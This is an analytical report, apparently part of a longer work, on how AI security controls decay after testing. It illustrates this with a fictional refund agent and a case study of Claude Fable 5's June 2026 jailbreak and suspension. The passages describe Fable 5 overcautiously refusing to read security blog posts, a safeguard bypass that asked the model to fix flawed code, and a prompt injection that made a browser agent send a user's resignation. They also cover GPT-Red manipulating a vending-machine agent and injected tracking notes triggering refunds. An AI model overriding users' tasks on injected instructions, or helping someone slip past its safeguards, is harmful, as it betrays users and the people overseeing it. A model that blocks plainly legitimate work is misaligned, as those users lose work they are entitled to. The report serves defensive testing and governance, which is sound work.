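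An upgrade that makes a model safer overall can still change which attacks work on it. In the Gemma study, attacks that had drawn harmful content from one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. If the shop's provider replaced the model and the programmers sent the January emails again, a clean result might mean only that the old attacks had stopped working. But Dziemian and colleagues found higher transfer rates when they reran prompt injections.

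*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) isolates one cause of such shifts, a change in the safety examples used in training. It compares how vulnerable pairs of models are to each prompt. On 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, the correlation was 0.85 between models trained by the same recipe, but only 0.39 when a single training run received different safety examples. On 1,212 jailbreaks written by people, the correlation was about 0.8 whether or not the safety examples changed. How well an old list of attacks predicts a model's weaknesses after an update therefore depends on the kind of attack.

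Such replacements are common. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous 12 months, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a live AI system while keeping the application around it. Of those companies, 45% had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model. The survey asked about performance, so it can't show how often a swap weakened security.

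### The setting changes

Suppose the shop makes three improvements during the year without changing the model. In May it lets the agent send goodwill vouchers, in July it connects the agent to the delivery company's tracking notes, and in September it lets the agent change delivery addresses.

The refund cap still works, but it sits in the payment software and doesn't apply to vouchers. The email filter doesn't screen the tracking notes, which contain text written by people outside the shop. A thief who can change a delivery address can steal the parcel without needing a refund. The January report covers none of these routes because they didn't exist when the team mapped the system.

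*How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) describes a controlled demonstration by researchers at the security company PromptArmor. They showed that text in a public channel of the workplace chat service Slack could influence how its AI assistant handled a user's private messages, and lead it to put private information into a link. The leak was possible because the assistant could read both public messages, which a stranger could write, and the user's private ones. Slack issued a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Kota recommends listing in every test record the changes that should trigger a rerun, such as a new data source or permission.

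The people around the agent also change their behavior. During the Christmas rush, staff who approved large refunds carefully in January may start approving them without checking, as the rival shop's employee did, even if the software has not changed.

### Attackers improve

A control can also weaken when the defender changes nothing, because attackers can switch to better models. In Franco's first round, for example, an uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks. By the second round, some months later, that model was no longer the strongest available, so Franco replaced it with a newer one. Criminals can make the same upgrade, and they don't need to be experts. Most of the successful attacks in the study took an automated attacker only one or two revisions, without human help.

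Attackers' skills also spread suddenly when somebody publishes a vulnerability, like the one that let AISI's experts break a system in 10 minutes.

Defenders improve too. Fixed tricks such as encoding a forbidden request had almost stopped working on the two models Franco tested with them, succeeding in 0.17% and 0.04% of nearly 47,000 attempts on each. But a shop must change its system to benefit from better defences, and the change brings its own risks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues for continued evaluation, noting that systems that have been through red teaming still face "evolving threats and user behaviors".

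Premise 4 can hold even if some attackers never get better. The thieves who write to this shop may be as clumsy in December as they were in January, but the shop can't learn that from a test in January.

### Would anyone notice?

Some changes in the agent are easy to notice. If it stopped answering emails, the shop would know within the hour. The shop would get no such signal if the agent became easier to fool. The change may even look like an improvement, because the agent would also pay honest customers with less fuss, and complaints would fall.

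In 2026, VentureBeat surveyed companies about AI that had passed its tests and then failed. *The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat, 2026) covers the June survey, and *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers the August survey. The October figures come from Kota.

| Survey | Whom the share describes | What had happened in their organisation | Share |
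|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 respondents | An agent or language-model feature passed internal evaluations, then caused a customer-facing failure within 12 months | 50% |
| August | Those of 140 respondents whose organisations test before release | The same, at least once | 61% |
| October | Respondents who test before release | Failures slipped past testing; about half of these reached customers | 42% |

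The shares aren't directly comparable. In June, 8% of respondents said they ran no such evaluations. If they are excluded, the June share is about 54%, and with so few respondents, the difference from August's 61% could easily be chance. The October question is broader because it includes failures that never reached a customer. If only about half of the reported failures did, the figure closest to the earlier question is roughly 21%. Kota describes the surveys as repeatedly finding 42% to 52%, a range that excludes the August result.

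The June and August respondents also chose to take part, so they may not represent companies in general. And a share of companies isn't a failure rate. If a company released 20 features in a year and each had a 3.4% chance of failing a customer, the company would have a 50% chance of at least one failure.

A failure in these surveys could be an incorrect output or a broken workflow that involved no attacker. The answers also don't show whether a test was poor from the start or was good until a later change made it obsolete. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that passing a test doesn't guarantee good performance in use, but weak evidence about how quickly security controls fail.

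Another answer from June is more relevant to premise 5. According to VentureBeat, 51% of organisations monitored only whether their agents were functioning, for example whether requests finished and how long they took. Only 23% automatically checked whether the answers were right. At the other companies, an agent tricked into paying a thief would appear to be working normally, because the payment would go through promptly and without an error message.

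### How quickly confidence could fall

A simple model illustrates how small monthly risks add up. Suppose that the shop's email filter really did work after the January repairs. Each month there is a chance *c* that some change to the system or its setting breaks it, and a chance *a* that a new attack does. If these chances are independent and nobody repairs the filter, the probability that it still holds after *n* months is

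((1 − *c*)(1 − *a*))ⁿ

With *c* = 5% and *a* = 3%, the probability after a year is (0.95 × 0.97)¹², or about 37%. It falls below 50% between the eighth and ninth months. The rates in the table are invented.

| Monthly chance that a change breaks it | Monthly chance that a new attack does | Still holds after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 96% | 91% | 83% |
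| 5% | 3% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 10% | 6% | 61% | 37% | 13% |

The answer after a year ranges from 13% to 83%, depending on rates that the January test can't provide. Two people could therefore accept the same model and disagree about whether the filter probably still works, only because they assume different rates.

The model is crude in other ways. Risk isn't spread evenly across months, because it is far higher in the week the provider replaces its AI model than in a quiet month. A filter seldom goes from working to broken in one step, and an update may improve it. The shop could estimate *c* by counting how many of its past changes broke a control, but only if it had tested after each one.

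### Four hard cases

A single test cannot by itself establish that a control will stay effective over time. An old control that still works does not refute this conclusion, which is not that controls stop working within a year. The following cases raise doubts about particular premises, but in each the extra confidence comes from something other than the test.

**A frozen model on an isolated machine.** A clinic uses an open-weight model, which it never updates, to summarise notes that staff type into a computer with no network connection. Premise 2 therefore doesn't apply, and premises 3 and 4 mostly don't, because the task stays the same and strangers can't reach the machine. In the decay model, *c* and *a* are both close to zero, so the test result is about as good in December as it was in January. The clinic still needs to show that nothing has changed, which it can do by comparing a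 cryptographic hash of the model's files with the one it took in January and checking who has used the machine and for what. If staff start pasting in letters from outside, strangers can reach the model through that text.

Freezing a model gives much less protection if the model is not also isolated. If changes pose no risk but new attacks have a 3% chance of breaking the filter each month, the probability that the filter holds for a year is 0.97¹², or 69%.

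A hard refund cap in ordinary code weakens premises 1 and 4. Because the cap is a fixed rule, a few test refunds show what will happen after any email, including those attackers have not yet written. Srivastava uses this kind of check, which rejects refunds over the limit whatever the model writes, as an example of a claim that a company can test.

Premises 2 and 3 still apply to the cap. Somebody could raise the limit for a sale and forget to lower it, or add a route around it, as the shop did with its vouchers. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that relied on the changed part. A new model would then invalidate the January jailbreak results but not the test of the cap, which would stand until something it depends on changed, such as the payment software. The scheme is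 sensible, but Srivastava acknowledges that it is untested. It also works only if the list of dependencies is complete, which in May would have required the shop to realise that vouchers were relevant to a limit on refunds.

Premise 5 is less alarming when defences are layered, because a change that breaks one control need not lead to a loss. Suppose the email filter and the login check each have a 37% chance of still holding after a year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.63², or 60%. If a single change can break both, that chance may be as low as 37%. The team can't tell from the January test which figure is closer to the truth, because both layers were working at the time.

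Layers can also make a broken control harder to notice. If the filter stops working in April but the login check still blocks the thieves, no money goes missing, so nobody investigates and the shop doesn't realize that only one layer still works.

A shop that has run its agent for a year without a known theft has evidence that the January test didn't provide. This evidence bears on premise 5, and its strength depends on how likely the shop would have been to notice a failure. Before the clean year is counted, the illustrative probability that the filter still holds is 37%. If a broken filter had a 20% chance of leading to a theft that the shop noticed, the clean year raises that probability to 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.8), or 42%. If the chance was 90%, the clean year raises it to 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.1), or 85%.

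Nobody may have attacked during the year, so even perfect monitoring would have found nothing. A shop can still learn a good deal from a quiet year if it matches every refund against a returned parcel or a confirmed loss. It will learn very little if it waits for customers to complain, because a thief who has just received £100 won't complain.

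## A test case: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, when its tests of the model were only days old and one was still running. Three days later it withdrew Fable 5 from every customer because the US government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards.

### What Anthropic tested and claimed

Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend important software through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the public, with extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. The hacking results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) show how much depended on those safeguards. In 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time,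 compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously the company's most capable public model.

The main safeguard against hacking has two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a second AI model that helps decide whether to block the request. When a request is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5 on most interfaces.

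Before the launch, several teams attacked these safeguards:

| Who attacked | What they attacked | Effort | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of the tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
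| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five on another technique | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Nothing |

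In the public bounty, 0.002% of attempts succeeded, while the automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks. Much of the gap arises because the first figure counts attempts and the second counts tasks, and the attacker could make hundreds of attempts at one task. After a block, it could also return to an earlier point in the conversation, which bounty participants couldn't do. Anthropic lists this restriction, the lack of automated access, and the use of a different model among the reasons for caution about the bounty.

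Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It also expected the classifiers to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI succeeded within hours, which fits that expectation only if "survive" means resisting a universal jailbreak. AISI warned against using the time it took to measure the safeguards' strength, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Its team was still trying to extend the attack when Anthropic released the model.

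### The bypass and the order

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found the bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with senior officials on 11 June, according to media reports that Nolan (2026) collected. Anthropic then asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report (Fortune, 2026).

According to Moussouris, whom Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but responded when asked to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so a safeguard that forbids finding flaws but permits repairing them will have trouble separating the two.

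The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It described the flaws the model had found as few, minor and already known. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

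CyberScoop reported that officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. But Nolan also lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported motives, so the jailbreak may not fully explain the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review had been needed.

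### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts requests about hacking into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, mostly help attackers. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are also part of a professional tester's job. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find, and benign uses include debugging. The classifiers are meant to stop the first two groups, but they can't separate the groups perfectly, so Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

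The shop could similarly tell its agent to refuse refunds above £60, even though the shop can bear a loss of £100. A customer who talks the agent into refunding £80 has beaten a safeguard without causing the loss the shop most wants to prevent.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests in the margin or, sometimes, ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak, unlike a universal one, unlocks only one dangerous behaviour. Anthropic considers every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor. That is easy to accept for the repairs, but the exploit code is harder to classify because Anthropic itself lists exploit development as high-risk.

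Even if the exploit code counts as harmful, Amazon's result doesn't contradict the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because getting past the safeguards in one case doesn't show that a single method would work in all cases. However, an attacker who wants only that one output doesn't need a universal jailbreak, so the claim gives limited comfort to anyone worried about one particular attack.

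The margin also interrupts legitimate users. Anthropic said the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Suppose the share was 4% and one session in 10,000 was malicious. Of every 10,000 sessions, the safeguards would interrupt 400, at least 399 of them from people who meant no harm. Security staff were especially likely to be interrupted. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it touched on security, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

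### What outsiders disputed

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's technique had revealed nothing dangerous. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same demonstration.

Several security experts agreed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Alex Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. Moussouris and others signed an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the controls, which they thought were weakening defenders. Techzine reported that more than a hundred experts were calling for this, and that Moussouris was the only outside expert who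 had read Amazon's report. The others were therefore relying on second-hand accounts of the evidence, though their argument that the model was valuable to defenders didn't depend on the report.

The comparison with weaker models shows that the published results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but not how far the technique could go. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, and a model that finds an easy flaw may or may not find a hard one when asked the same way. To settle this, testers would have to try the technique on flaws that only a model like Mythos 5 can find. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes no such test.

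Before the launch, Anthropic had also tested Fable 5 on easy tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that any failure would probably be due to the safeguards. By that standard, success on an easy task is evidence of a gap in the safeguards, even if other models can do the task too. Amazon had found a gap, and the comparison with weaker models showed only that the outputs obtained through it so far were harmless.

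Other researchers questioned the general impression of strength. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), published on 15 June, found that both models resisted most attacks but that the remaining weakness was "larger than aggregate framing suggests", mainly because of attacks that adapted to the model's answers. The study covered ten kinds of harm, so only part of it is relevant to a dispute about hacking. This first version counted a jailbreak when at least two of three AI judges agreed, while the later, expanded version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, required at least four of five.

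Companies that measure models' abilities complained instead that they couldn't be sure what they were measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so a tester who overlooked the log could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. The evaluation company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions: 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The article adds that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, which could make a score out of date.

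### The repair and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique and said it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The remaining cases might yield some information, but Anthropic judged it not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so customers couldn't judge whether the better blocking was worth the extra false alarms.

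The 99% describes one known technique, so it doesn't indicate how long the classifier would hold up against an adaptive attacker.

Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't claim that. Outsiders would need CAISI's own report to check either claim, but administration officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

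On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, referring to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. DW reported on a letter from Lutnick that also mentioned promises by Anthropic, including one to look for and address security risks, so the new classifier was only part of what had changed.

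### Did the testing fail?

The testing arguably failed, because teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours, yet a request to fix some code got past the safeguards within three days of the launch. The testers' instructions may explain why they missed it. Anthropic had pointed many of them towards plainly offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or taking over a target system, and a request to fix code looks like ordinary programming. The testers might never have found it, even with more hours on the same tasks.

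On the other reading, the process worked. Anthropic had predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and wanted friendly researchers to find the serious ones before criminals did. Amazon's researchers were friendly, nobody has tied the technique to an actual attack, and Anthropic produced a repair in under three weeks. But the model was switched off while Anthropic did this, so the episode doesn't show how well the company would contain a serious jailbreak while millions of people were using the model. The government's order also came as a surprise, which makes it hard to describe as part of the plan.

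The second reading describes the tests more accurately, because Amazon's finding didn't refute what Anthropic had claimed from them. The first reading is right that the tests had missed something easy to find. Neither reading supports the idea that the safeguards had weakened since testing. Nobody has reported a change to them between 9 and 12 June, so the request would probably have worked on launch day as well. Unlike the shop's January test, which may be out of date by December, Anthropic's tests were current but incomplete. The episode shows that a test covers only the attacks that testers try, but it gives almost no evidence about how quickly controls decay. Anthropic then replaced the classifier to fix the problem, which made the earlier results out of date too.

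The larger failure was in governance. Anthropic and the government had no agreed rule for how serious a jailbreak must be before a company withdraws a model, whereas the shop decided before its test that a 1% success rate would stop the launch. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that produced forbidden answers to every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied. That bypass was much broader than Amazon's, but the order against Anthropic was the first of its kind. An official could argue that Fable 5 had more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards, but without a published rule, nobody could check whether that was the reason for the difference.

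### A scale for jailbreaks

After the return, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help hackers, written with Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
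- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public one gets full marks.

The sum gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

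One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it was, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the model adds no capability. If a model had found the same flaw in December 2021, the jailbreak would have received a higher level because, by assumption, attackers had no other tool that could find it.

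Amazon's technique would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that it added nothing to what weaker models offer. It would score high on discoverability, since newspapers printed the request, but that score wouldn't count. If the technique could also uncover flaws that weaker models miss, the gain would be above zero and the other scores would count. On this scale, much of the June dispute depends on whether the technique can uncover such flaws, which testers can investigate.

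The scale measures jailbreaks against the alternatives, so if a rival releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 are rated less severe, even though attackers as a whole are better off. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, but less sense for a government that wants to know how much danger all the models together create.

Resilient Cyber's main objection is that the scale doesn't account for where the model is used. The same jailbreak matters far more when the model can change a company's live systems than when it only answers customers' questions. The shop is a more extreme case. A trick that wins refunds would presumably get CJS-0 because it provides no hacking ability, even though the shop would lose money. Resilient Cyber also doubts that AI companies should maintain a scale for rating flaws in their own products, and would prefer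 a body such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

### What changed by September

Anthropic was using the scale by 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. The new model's *System Card* (2026) also describes a change of policy. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers, and exploit development. Much of what Amazon's researchers needed a workaround to get in June was therefore allowed less than three months later. The new safeguards also raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

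Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it obtained one by combining harmless-looking pieces from Fable 5.1 with work by a less capable model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do as well on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 again adds no capability, but testing one model at a time would still miss attacks that combine two.

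Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Anthropic had removed two tasks from the test, added seven and rerun it on both models, so the September results can be compared with each other but not with the 5% from June.

The headline claim also changed. In June Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5 or 5.1. Its example of a critical jailbreak was one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack on a highly capable model. A universal jailbreak that experts took months to find and kept secret might not count as critical, so the two statements may not rule out the same thing.

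## Continuous testing and what it can show

Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifier in June and released a new model in September, and testers had to attack the safeguards again after each change. In continuous testing, an organisation repeats such tests on a schedule and after relevant changes, and acts on the results.

In its guidance on monitoring the security of government computer systems, NIST (2011) uses "continuous" to mean that assessments are frequent enough to support decisions about risk, not that they never pause. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7*, which covers one of NIST's security controls, adds that different types of control may need different frequencies. At the shop, the refund cap can go months without a test if nobody changes the payment software, but the email filter needs more frequent tests because attackers may send it something new every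 week.

Nobody has established how often AI systems should be tested. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies. Participants agreed that AI needs monitoring after release but left the timing open, and one asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

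### Four activities

Srivastava argues that continuous assurance doesn't require rerunning every test all the time, and divides the work into four activities:

- A calendar review checks whether evidence and permissions are still current. The finance director's exception for dishonest customers lapses on 30 June, so somebody has to review it then.
- Monitoring compares signals from the live system with limits that the shop chose in advance, such as ten automatic refunds in an hour.
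- In a scheduled challenge, testers attack the controls or deliberately break one, to see whether the others hold and whether the alarms go off.
- A reassessment follows an event, such as a new model, a theft or a near miss. It establishes which of the old evidence still applies.

A calendar review can confirm that a report is recent but not that it was any good, and Srivastava warns that monitoring "does not show that controls work". A busy company may still be tempted to stop after these first two, since neither needs attackers.

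Monitoring also prevents losses only if someone responds to the alerts. Suppose the shop's alarms detect 80% of wrongful refunds, staff respond in time to half of those, and their response stops the payment 90% of the time. Monitoring then prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%, of the losses. Alarms that detected every wrongful refund would raise this only to 45%, so the shop might gain more by having someone read the alerts at weekends.

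### A schedule for the refund agent

Srivastava recommends that the shop retest its controls at least every quarter. This is more to protect customers' data than money, because the shop can sometimes recover a refund but can't take back an address once a stranger has seen it. The interval could shrink to a month if the evidence goes out of date. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* also suggests testing high-risk agents quarterly and others twice a year, with extra tests after a significant change such as a model upgrade. Their agreement on quarterly testing is weaker evidence than it seems, because both offer these intervals as starting points and neither derives them from data on how quickly controls fail.

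The shop could follow the schedule below. The numbers are invented, and every test runs on a copy of the system that moves no money.

| Trigger | What the shop tests | What blocks a release or stops automatic refunds | When the result expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | 50 stored attacks and 50 honest requests | A stored attack that works again | The next night |
| New wording in the system prompt | Every stored attack, 20 times each, and 200 honest requests | A stored attack that works again, or more than 10 honest customers refused | At the next change to the prompt or model |
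| New model | The same tests, plus 473 fresh attack emails | More than one wrongful refund from the fresh emails | At the next model change, or after 90 days |
| New tool, data source or permission | Every new point that outsiders can influence, then attacks through it | Any way around a payment limit or into another account | When the tool or its permissions change, or after 90 days |
| Change to the payment software | Refunds of £100 and £101, a second refund to one account, and vouchers | Any payment above a limit | At the next change to that software, or after a year |
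| Every month | 50 false requests among those that staff approve | Staff catch fewer than 45 | After a month |
| Every quarter | Attacks by people who haven't seen the stored tests, with some controls switched off in turn | A successful attack with all controls on, or an alarm that stays silent | After 90 days |
| A theft or near miss | The attack that caused it, and variations | Automatic refunds stop until a retest is clean | When a part that the repair relies on changes |

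The nightly run exists because a provider can change a model without telling its customers. The run is too small to detect a slight weakening, but it should reveal a large one within a day or two.

Someone also has to decide how big a change is. In Srivastava's scheme, a piece of evidence becomes invalid after a major change to a part it critically depends on. A minor change requires rerunning the test. After a patch, the smallest kind of change, a person only has to confirm that the evidence still holds. If nobody has recorded what the evidence depends on, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.

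This saves a lot of work but depends on judging changes correctly in advance. OpenAI, for example, misjudged its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The shop would be wise to treat every new model version as a major change, whatever the provider calls it. Small changes can also add up. After thirty harmless edits, the system prompt may be very different from the one the testers attacked, so Srivastava recommends a limit on accumulated patches.

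The 473 emails in the table solve a problem that a single test doesn't have. In January the shop required 300 clean attempts, which was reasonable for one launch. But an agent with a true success rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the shop's 1% threshold, would fail that test 26% of the time. If the shop released twelve good versions in a year, it would block about three of them. Staff who see good releases blocked for no apparent reason will soon look for a way around the test. With 473 emails and one permitted success, the shop still has 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and the good agent passes 92% of the time. (The programmers should still fix whatever caused the one success.)

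The easiest way to get around a test is to rerun it until the agent passes. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 300-email test once, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five runs. The shop therefore has to count every run and restart the count only after a real fix to the agent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that auditors write down their questions, measures and success criteria before they see any results.

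### Finding, fixing, rerunning and keeping

Suppose the shop had this schedule in July, when it connected the agent to the delivery company's tracking notes. The new data source triggers a test, and the team finds that text in a note leads to a refund in 12 of 40 tries.

The programmers first reproduce the result on a copy with the same model and prompt, so that they can later tell whether their repair made the difference. They disconnect the notes that afternoon to contain the problem. To repair it, they give the agent only the delivery status and date, with no free text that a stranger could write.

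A colleague who didn't write the repair then reruns the 40 tries, along with some new variations, all the stored attacks and a batch of honest requests. The attacks fail, but the agent now refunds customers whose parcels are with a neighbour, because only the notes recorded that. This illustrates why Srivastava treats every repair as a new claim that needs its own evidence. The programmers add "left with neighbour" to the list of delivery statuses, and the colleague tests again.

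Finally, the shop keeps the attack as a regression test. It should store the attacker's goal and the starting conditions as well as the attack's wording, and write new variations for each run. Otherwise the programmers could pass the test by blocking one sentence. In Srivastava's version of the loop, nobody can close a finding until it has changed at least one thing about future testing.

Srivastava describes an invented refund agent of the same kind. In 3 of 20 scenarios, a hidden instruction made the agent request a refund above its limit. The company added a check on the server, outside the model. The attack could still make the agent request the money, but none of 60 forced attempts produced a payment. A tester would have had to check both the agent's requests and the payments to see that the repair worked, but that the agent was still easy to fool and only the server check was stopping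 the payments. Even then, Srivastava would let the agent handle only 5% of customer requests for 30 days, because there was no evidence yet from anything like real use.

### OpenAI's automated attackers

A large developer can automate much of this loop. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding the model for attacks that worked. Before settling on an attack, the model could test a draft in a simulator, which returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the draft and try again. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI's model had an advantage over them.

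OpenAI's testing found an attack on the agent in its Atlas browser that used a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against this class of attack, strengthened the safeguards around it and released it to all Atlas users. The company also reported attack strategies that hadn't appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. It published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer the browser became. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

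Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presented a stronger attacker of the same name, which learned by self-play against a group of defending models trained at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, and a defender earned one when it resisted the attack and finished its original task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could have earned its reward by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones. Each scenario specified what counted as success and what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page.

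OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios it hadn't trained on, using a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues had run. Against GPT-5.1, an older model, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. A scenario counts as a success if at least one attack worked, so these rates depend on how many attempts each side made, which OpenAI doesn't report. A program may outscore more skilled human testers by making more attempts. Real attackers can also automate their attempts, however, so the comparison matters to defenders even if this partly explains GPT-Red's higher score.

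In another trial, closer to the shop's situation, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the real agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The system's fixed minimum price of 50 cents held, as the shop's refund cap would, but it was far too low to protect the stock.

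OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Against GPT-Red's own direct prompt injections, it failed 0.05% of the time. OpenAI also reports that the model's ordinary abilities didn't suffer and that it didn't start refusing legitimate requests.

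That is one failure in 2,000 attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of succeeding, an attacker would need about 1,400 attempts for an even chance of success and would have a 99% chance of at least one success in 10,000. A person typing emails would probably give up before then, but an attacker could use a program to keep sending them. If the shop blocked the attacker after five emails, the chance of a successful attack would be 0.25%.

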